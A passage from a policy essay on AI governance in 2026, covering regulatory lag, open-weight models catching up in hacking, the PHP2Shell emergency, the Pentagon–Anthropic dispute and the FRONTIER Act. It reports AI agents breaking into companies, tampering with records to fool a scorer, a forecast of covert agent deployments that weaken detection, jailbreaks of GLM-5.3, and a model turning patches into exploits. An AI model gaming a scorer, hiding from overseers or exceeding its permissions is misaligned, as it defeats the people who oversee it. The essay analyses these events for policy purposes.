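| OpenAI's alert, after the first sighting | 1.8 months | 1.4 times |
| The White House pledge, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 2 months | 1.5 times |
| California's lawsuit, after OpenAI's disclosure | 3.9 months | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic's discovery of its January incident | About 7 months | 4 times |
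| A law that takes effect a year after an accident | 12 months | 10 times |
| A California law passed in 2027 and in force from January 2028, after OpenAI's disclosure | 17.4 months | 28 times |

Companies began making fixes within days and published them within weeks. Executive action took longer and produced only the voluntary September pledge. Congress had passed no law in response by early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure. California's usual timetable for new laws is much shorter than that of the European Union, whose AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models. Even so, by the time a California law prompted by the July attack took effect, the agents it applied to would probably be very different from the ones that caused the attack.

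Task length does not measure danger, however, so a tenfold rise doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. METR (2026) cautions that the time horizon isn't how long a model can work alone, and that it is imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. A horizon based on success half the time may overstate a model's usefulness to a business that needs reliability and understate the danger from a group of agents that can try thousands of times and needs to succeed only once.

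Danger also depends on what a model is inclined to do and what it can reach. Anthropic's models broke into real companies with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, because someone had left the internet connected. The newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulation than Mythos 5. Better safeguards could make a more capable model safer to use. One new skill, such as helping with a pathogen, could also make a model far more dangerous even if its time horizon hardly changed.

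Some people also doubt that the trend describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times longer than the tasks in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. This gap is a good reason not to read the horizon as the length of job a company can hand to a model. But hacking resembles METR's tasks more than office work does, because an agent can usually check at once whether an attack has succeeded.

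The calculation is most useful for judging how long a safety rule will fit the systems it governs. A rule based on a specific failure, such as agents leaving notes in shared software, could be obsolete before it takes effect. A duty to monitor agents and stop them when they exceed their permissions would last longer.

### Accidents that leave no time to learn

Learning from accidents works only if people survive the accidents and keep control afterwards. A released pathogen could kill millions before anyone finished investigating, and a permanent loss of control would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to learn about these dangers from smaller events, which may not happen before a large one.

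Suppose nine smaller accidents occur for every catastrophe, in random order. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then 1 in 10. If people notice only a third of the smaller accidents, they get three warnings per catastrophe instead of nine, and the chance that the catastrophe comes before any warning rises to 1 in 4. The ratio is invented, but poor detection makes it much riskier to rely on learning from accidents. Anthropic noticed none of its four incidents until it went looking for them.

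Future agents may also be harder to catch. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents tampered with their records to fool a scorer and made little effort to deceive people, but similar methods could hide misbehavior from human investigators. Cotra expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a covert deployment running inside an AI company. Such a deployment could weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit more capable models as the company builds them.

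Cotra says that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is a personal impression, and the agents were far from unified. They got in each other's way, and some refused to help or tried to stop the others. But an investigator who had read the transcripts found the attack much worse than expected, which is a good reason not to assume the next accident will be as easy to see.

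Automated AI research could leave companies and governments less time to react to accidents. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress during a one-year legislative delay as it once made in two years. If automation halved the doubling time of AI time horizons to 1.8 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow a hundredfold during a year's delay.

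Lifland and colleagues now forecast that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The main evidence against such forecasts is that models still have weak research judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The 2027 date is therefore quite uncertain, but officials would face a problem even if it is years too early, because the acceleration happens inside companies. By the time the public sees an accident with one model, the company may be using a much stronger one to build the next.

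AI can also speed up the response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, far more than people could have read, using automated scans and having Claude review the suspicious cases. OpenAI wants monitoring systems that can eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. These tools can cut the delay from weeks to minutes if the models doing the monitoring are reliable, but courts and legislatures have no comparable way to speed up.

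### What warning shots lead to

OpenAI also calls the July attack a "warning shot", and many people hope that such events will persuade governments to act. There is some precedent for this. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Reformers had been trying to pass a stronger drug law since 1933, and within a year of the deaths Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

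Alarm can also produce laws that go too far or get misused. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 11, 2001, attacks, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had wrongly relied on one of its provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. In other cases, very little may change. After hackers stole data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, Congress made credit freezes free but passed no general data-security law in the years that followed.

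The 2026 break-ins have so far been more like the Equifax breach. They injured nobody, and most people never noticed any effect. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued in a letter about Meta's incident that the country could not wait for a "more consequential incident" before setting federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure, but Congress has not yet set any.

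A deadly accident would probably end the delay, but legislators might then write rules before they understood what had gone wrong. A law drafted in the first week of August 2026 would have relied on OpenAI's account of agents stealing answers and Anthropic's account of a configuration mistake. It might have required sealed test environments, which would have helped, but ignored the training that taught models to cheat. Better explanations took about five more weeks, even with both companies cooperating. Legislators could avoid some of these mistakes by preparing general rules now, as the drug reformers had done, and adding the technical details after investigators report.

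## The spread of dangerous capabilities, and defences against them

A developer that learns from its accidents can fix only its own models. Within months, other people may have models with the same capabilities but weaker safeguards or none. Whether the risk of misuse stays tolerable therefore depends partly on how quickly dangerous capabilities spread beyond the leading companies, and on what defenders do before that happens.

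### How capabilities spread

Releasing a model's weights openly is the most direct way for dangerous capabilities to spread, and the developer can't reverse it. People with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains.

Safeguards on open models can be weak even before anyone removes them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The testers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the nonprofit SaferAI found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none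 of SaferAI's hacking or dangerous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

A developer can also copy a stronger closed model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Researchers suspected Z.ai of doing something similar for GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and Z.ai did not comment.

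Other developers may work out the method for themselves. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning. By the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out. DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1, but OpenAI said it had evidence of distillation, so outsiders can't always tell whether a developer rediscovered a method or copied it.

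### Theft and security levels

The last route is theft. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers each should keep out:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
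- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states
- Level 5: those states' top-priority operations

RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited this judgment in February 2026, when it made its strongest safeguards recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's position is reasonable, because a company can't buy this level of protection on the market, and strict isolation would slow its researchers while its rivals carried on as before.

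Protecting only one company does little to prevent the theft of a model, since a thief needs only one copy. Suppose five companies have similar models and each runs an independent 10% risk of theft a year. The chance that someone steals at least one model in a given year is 41%. If one company eliminates its risk, the chance falls only to 34%.

These are good reasons for a shared standard, but each company can also use them as an excuse for not meeting it alone. The average score of 17% for weight security in Wang and colleagues' study suggests that outsiders can hardly check what companies do in the meantime. A government could set a security standard and help companies reach it without deciding which models they build.

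### Measuring the delay

Raschka, a machine learning researcher, takes an open-weight model's overall score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for hacking. Epoch AI lists its overall estimates in *Open-weight models*. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, run their own tests.

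| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days when the weights came out; 93 days by December 3, 2026 |
| Raschka | Overall | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | 175 days when the weights came out; 177 days by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Average since January 2026 | 4 months (May 2026) |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months (October 2026) |
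| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months (July 2026) |
| CAISI | Overall and hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |

The headline figures of three months overall and six to seven months in hacking are for different models. Epoch AI published its hacking estimate in October, before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4.

Both figures also include time that passed after the open model came out. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, which is how Kimi's gap grew from 64 days to 93. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a hacking score of 160, which closed models passed in April. Z.ai published the weights in late August, so the delay at release was only four to five months. This shorter figure matters most to defenders, because it measures how long they had before anyone could download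 the capability.

Open-weight models still seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. That model came out about five months before Kimi's weights, whereas the lag on Raschka's overall measure was two months. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general ability, and Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. A developer can bring one dangerous skill close to the frontier while its model remains mediocre at other things, so an overall average is a poor guide to how much warning defenders will get.

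The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers may be tuning their models to tests they can see, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

### What open models are good for

Open models have large benefits, some of them for safety. AISI's researchers need access to weights for part of their work on making models easier to understand. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and the provider can't change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal.

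Open models also put pressure on prices. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and has long campaigned for open software, argues that open models prevent any one company from controlling access to AI. This argument is a strong one for anyone who shares Davidson and Hadshar's worry about concentrated power, because if a few companies owned all the capable models, they or their government could cut off a critic, a competitor or a whole country.

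The low price also helps criminals, but the benefits are strongest for models that fall well short of the most dangerous capabilities, and those models account for most use.

### Using the time

Defensive acceleration, or getting protections ready before AI makes attacks easy, comes from the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Buterin argues that some technologies help defenders more than attackers, and that a society with plenty of them can stay safe without much central control. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for judging whether a claim is true.

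Buterin revised the idea in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), which addresses the objection that powerful AI may arrive before the defenses do. It supports liability rules and, if those prove too weak, hardware controls that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Giving governments that power would go beyond light-touch governance. Later in 2025, Buterin criticized *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, for giving the leading AI extraordinary powers while leaving everyone else's defenses much as they are today.

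Staged release is the main way AI companies put defensive acceleration into practice. A company gives a new model to defenders first, so they can find flaws before attackers have anything similar. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations. Fasano and colleagues say these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai used a shorter staged release, delaying GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

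Two weeks is enough time to find many software flaws but not to fix them everywhere, because the software maker has to write and test each patch, and then millions of people have to install it.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, explains that researchers noticed worrying bugs in it in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a server without a password.

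Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, about the flaws, and they spent months secretly getting fixes to the largest web hosts. The foundation released the fixes to everyone on October 21. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports attempted attacks from October 17, four days before the release. On the day of the release, many operators weren't sure whether they ran PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

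Reports disagree about the damage. Arghire described mass activity soon after the release, and Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, wrote of an exploit that "ravages servers". But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found that by October 26 the confirmed successful attacks were on a researcher's decoy servers. Whittaker had expected a wave of break-ins but saw none at first. Many attempts with few known successes would explain most of the disagreement. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

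A simple model shows why telling the largest hosts early was so useful. Suppose operators repair half of the remaining vulnerable servers every ten days. If attackers need two weeks to turn the published fix into a working attack, about 38% of servers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI lets them do it in two days, about 87% are. But if 60% of servers had the fix before it became public, only about 35% of all servers would be vulnerable even to the two-day attack. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that good coordination can make up for a large increase in attackers' speed.

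*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 was given fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model used them to build web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 and took at most 48 hours, after more than $100,000 of preparation. A similar effort against Chrome failed. The paper recommends that software makers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and that they ship them faster.

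Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued a few weeks before the PHP emergency that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and little visibly changed in the month after its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this but is nervous about it, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a costly overhaul of the software industry. The evidence so far supports him against predictions of immediate disaster, but it covers only a few months, during which defenders benefited from the head start that he considers less important.

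PHP was also lucky that its flaws were hard to exploit, that the people who built the first known attack reported it, and that the largest hosts cooperated. The foundation's director told Reuters that the foundation had one full-time staff member. Defensive acceleration for software would mean paying many more people to do this work, and governments or the companies that rely on free software would have to fund it. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should put their effort into this work because they can't contain the models.

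### Biology

A software maker can copy one repair to every affected machine at almost no cost, but nobody can do that for human bodies. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December. Although that was extraordinarily fast, manufacturing the vaccine and giving it to people took much longer. A pathogen also spreads by itself, whereas an attacker who breaks into one server still has to reach the next.

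These differences support the MIRI team's doubt that defenders could block biological attacks. If there are 100 serious attempts and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is still 63%. The delay before open models catch up doesn't help much if the defense takes a decade to build.

The best reply is that defenders don't have to prepare for each pathogen separately. Better ventilation, air filters and good masks work against almost anything that spreads through the air, and sewage monitoring can reveal an outbreak early. The need for materials and laboratory skill, which Narayanan and Kapoor stress, also reduces the number of serious attempts. With 10 attempts instead of 100, the chance that at least one gets past the defences falls to about 10%.

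That is a good argument for building these defenses, but it doesn't show that they will be ready in time. Filters have to go into millions of buildings, and few owners will pay for protection against an attack that may never come. The argument also doesn't address loss of control, since a capable AI system that works against people could interfere with their defenses. For biological weapons, light-touch governance today relies mainly on the difficulty of laboratory work and on developers' safeguards, and open release removes those safeguards.

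### Which measures are still light

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen. Many already do voluntarily, and a 2024 US framework tied federal research money to buying from suppliers that screen. A law could require every supplier to screen orders without restricting AI developers.

Screening needs regular updates. Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. The improved programs caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. A buyer could also evade screening by splitting an order among suppliers or using a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory, so rules would have to cover both.

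| Measure | Who has to act | Who decides whether to release an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | DNA suppliers | The developer |
| Sharing news of software flaws | Researchers, software makers and AI companies | The developer |
| Security standards for model weights | AI companies | The developer |
| Voluntary staged release | AI companies | The developer |
| Compulsory limits on open release | AI companies | The developer for closed release, the state for open release |
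| Chip export controls | Chipmakers and data centers | The developer, with less computing power if it is Chinese |

Disclosing flaws works best when someone can fix them quickly. Weaknesses in cryptography can take years to fix, which helps explain why the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some research.

Limits on open release go beyond a light touch because they take a major decision away from the company. A compulsory six-month delay would be milder than a ban and would give defenders a predictable amount of time to prepare. But an American limit would currently achieve little on its own, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's figures, the best American one trails them by about three months. Attackers would download a Chinese model such as Kimi instead, and American researchers and small companies would lose the most. Mozilla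 reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The United States can affect Chinese models indirectly, through the chips that companies use to train them. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centers abroad, a gap that Lambert (2026) calls the "remote access loophole" in *Podcast #21*. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

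Export controls leave American developers free but are a heavy intervention in trade. They can't recall weights that are already public, though they might lengthen the next delay. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access completely. If Chinese developers fell behind and the leading open models were American, the delay at release would be closer to Ergo's 175 days than Kimi's 64. Almost four extra months would be very useful to people repairing software but make little difference to people fitting air filters in every school and office.

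## How governments move beyond a light touch

Chip export controls leave American developers free to choose what they build, but the MIRI team expects that freedom to shrink as AI gains military and economic importance. Many people share the intuition that no government will leave such a strategic technology to private companies for long.

In the United States, strategically important industries have usually been privately owned, with the state as a major customer and often as a licensing authority. The armed forces, for example, have long bought aircraft, rockets and satellites from private companies. The federal government has sometimes taken control, as when it took over the railroads in December 1917 and ran the telephone network for a year from July 1918. Congress also made nuclear technology a government monopoly in 1946, but from 1954 it let private companies build reactors under license.

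Government takeovers have been rare and have needed a legal basis. When President Truman ordered the seizure of steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. Presidents do have some existing powers over private companies. President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require AI developers to report their largest training runs, in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Nobody knows how much more courts would let a president do under that act. Persuasion is quicker and legally safer, and the federal government used it heavily in 2026.

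### Testing by invitation

The White House order of June 2, 2026 concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests and a classified threshold to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, chosen jointly by the developer and the government, get the model.

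The order explicitly bars mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, which limits officials who might want to turn the scheme into a license without anyone's approval. But it doesn't bind Congress, and a president can replace one order with another. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. A company planning its releases around such an order can't count on it lasting.

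On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on September 10.

A 30-day delay can matter commercially. By Raschka's measure, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released its weights. If every American developer waited an extra 30 days and Moonshot didn't, almost half of that lead would disappear.

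### When a request stops being voluntary

A request is legally voluntary if refusing it breaks no rule, but a company also considers what else it might lose by refusing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise companies that the order doesn't penalize them for staying out, but that doing so may put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources early or becoming trusted partners.

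Suppose a voluntary 30-day wait would cost a developer $100 million, and losing the government's favor would cost it $2 billion. The developer is better off complying if it thinks refusing carries more than a 5% chance of losing that favor. Even if nobody makes a threat, every company could treat the wait as compulsory while officials sincerely regard it as optional. If the government then visibly punishes one company over an unrelated refusal, the others will raise their estimates of the risk, and requests that used to be optional will become harder to turn down.

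### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. government punished one AI developer, Anthropic, which had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The designation restricts the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

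Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

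The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not software suppliers, should decide which lawful things an army does. An army that depends on a model also has to worry that the supplier will object during an operation. Anthropic's supporters can answer that a company may decline to sell its product for a particular use, and that the buyer would ordinarily respond by going to another supplier. A designation that affects other companies' work goes well beyond that response.

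The dispute is good evidence that the government won't leave militarily useful AI entirely to its makers. But it gives little reason to think that greater government involvement, even for national security reasons, would make AI safer, because the company wanted the restrictions and the government wanted them removed. The Pentagon also left the central decision in light-touch governance to Anthropic, which still chooses which models to train and release. Four days after the ruling, Amodei was at the White House to sign the voluntary accord.

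### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report cited in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

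The companies responded with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), which did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. This was part of what the agency reportedly wanted, but the companies still decided for themselves whether to continue the research.

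The NSA has tried to limit the publication of research before. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist working on encryption, and lifted it after protests. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA officials recommended, over Davida's dissent, that researchers voluntarily show the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The scheme depended on a small field whose members mostly knew one another, and it could not restrict work done abroad.

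AI makes the agency's request easier to meet but less likely to be enough. A few companies have the strongest models, so officials need to persuade only a few chief executives. But other developers may reach the same abilities within months. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A short delay would still be worthwhile if people used it to start replacing vulnerable systems.

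### What secrecy costs

The government has decent reasons to classify a hacking threshold. Publishing it would tell foreign governments what the NSA can test for, and developers could tune a model to score just below it. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as how officials choose trusted partners or what happens when they find something alarming.

The June scheme lets officials observe companies, but the public has almost no way to see what the officials do. If a developer releases a strong hacking model two days after finishing it, outsiders can't tell whether the model scored below the threshold, the NSA needed only a day with it, or the company refused to share it. Competitors can't tell whether officials treated everyone alike.

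The government could fix much of this without revealing the threshold. It could publish how many models it received, how long it kept them, how often it raised concerns, and whether developers changed anything in response. Congressional committees could see the classified parts.

### The bills in Congress

Passing a law takes longer than making a request, but it at least lets companies and voters see who has power over what. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad discussion draft in June 2026. After seven weeks of comments, they reworked its frontier-model provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it in July with two more sponsors from each party.

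| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a model | What happens to state law | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June) | Would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing office, into law | Unclear | Overrides laws on developing models for three years, but not laws on using them | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Private verifiers, licensed by the government and hired by the largest developers | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Overrides state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | In two House committees |
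| Senate draft (September) | Undecided | The federal government; the company can go to court | Overrides state laws on certain risks | Under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Evaluators, who need no license | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws; Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording | A company's proposal |
| House Democrat's liability draft | Courts examine conduct after harm | Not its subject | Unclear | Draft |

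Roll Call (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. A document from Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those that would be overridden. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes the draft's four parts, which cover frontier models, workforce changes, cybersecurity and research.

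The Senate draft is the least settled. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the negotiators hadn't decided how much power the government would have. Senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, while Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) says the commerce secretary could enforce the duty of care by asking developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

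Anthropic's draft AI safety bill became public only because Politico obtained and published it on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough".

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

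The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of these proposals, sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a frontier developer. A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a "very large" one, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion.

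Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, as California's SB 53 already requires. Unlike SB 53, the proposal would have federal officials set minimum requirements for what the framework contains. An outside auditor would check each year whether the company had followed it. The lower revenue threshold would also cover some start-ups that the state laws miss, though not those with almost no sales.

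Very large developers must also hire a licensed verifier, independent of the AI industry, to judge whether their precautions are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grants the licenses and can revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be unacceptably dangerous. The under secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time. Developers still choose their verifier, so they could look for a lenient one, but the threat of losing its license makes leniency riskier for a verifier than for a private auditor.

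Under the bill, a company's precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This test would allow very large risks. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion would pass even with a 19% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, because the expected loss is only $190 billion. The bill has no upper limit on risk like those Britain's HSE applies, and most of the benefits could go to the company's customers while everyone bore the risk.

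The bill's reporting rule is better than California's because it treats "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control," so a company could dispute that.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It covers development and internal use as well as release, so an order could apply to a model that has never been used outside the lab. It also covers modified copies and, unless the secretary decides otherwise, later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

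Suppose the secretary issues a provisional order on March 1. Normally the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the secretary can skip this if there isn't time. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, where the government must show adequate evidence. The secretary decides within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires by April 15 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final order, backed by written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, so the two orders together could stop the model until about mid-July. The secretary could renew the final order by making new findings.

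Courts can't lift the provisional order in the meantime, except on constitutional grounds. They can review a final order but may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, breaks the law or abuses the secretary's discretion. At the rate METR has measured, the length of the tasks AI can do would more than double between March and July. A wrongly suspended company could lose its place among the leading AI developers before a judge ruled in its favor.

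Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to persuade a court before it could block anything. That protects companies much better against error and political spite, but it also gives a dangerous model more time to run. In an emergency, a delay of a few days might matter more than the court's decision. Congress could reduce this conflict by allowing an immediate order that lapsed after, say, a week unless a judge confirmed it.

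Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day in fines. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $36 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop a determined company. The bill also allows up to ten years in prison for willful violations, a penalty executives would probably take more seriously.

Neither version amounts to licensing, because officials have to single out a model and justify stopping it. But if orders became frequent, developers might start asking the secretary informally whether each new model would trigger one. The emergency power would then work much like a license, but without published criteria.

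The FRONTIER Act would also give companies an unusual protection. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If an official imposed such a restriction by other means, it would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. Officials would therefore have to make written findings and notify Congress in some cases where they might otherwise pressure a company privately. The protection wouldn't have helped Anthropic against the Pentagon, whose restrictions rested on other grounds.

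### What would happen to state laws

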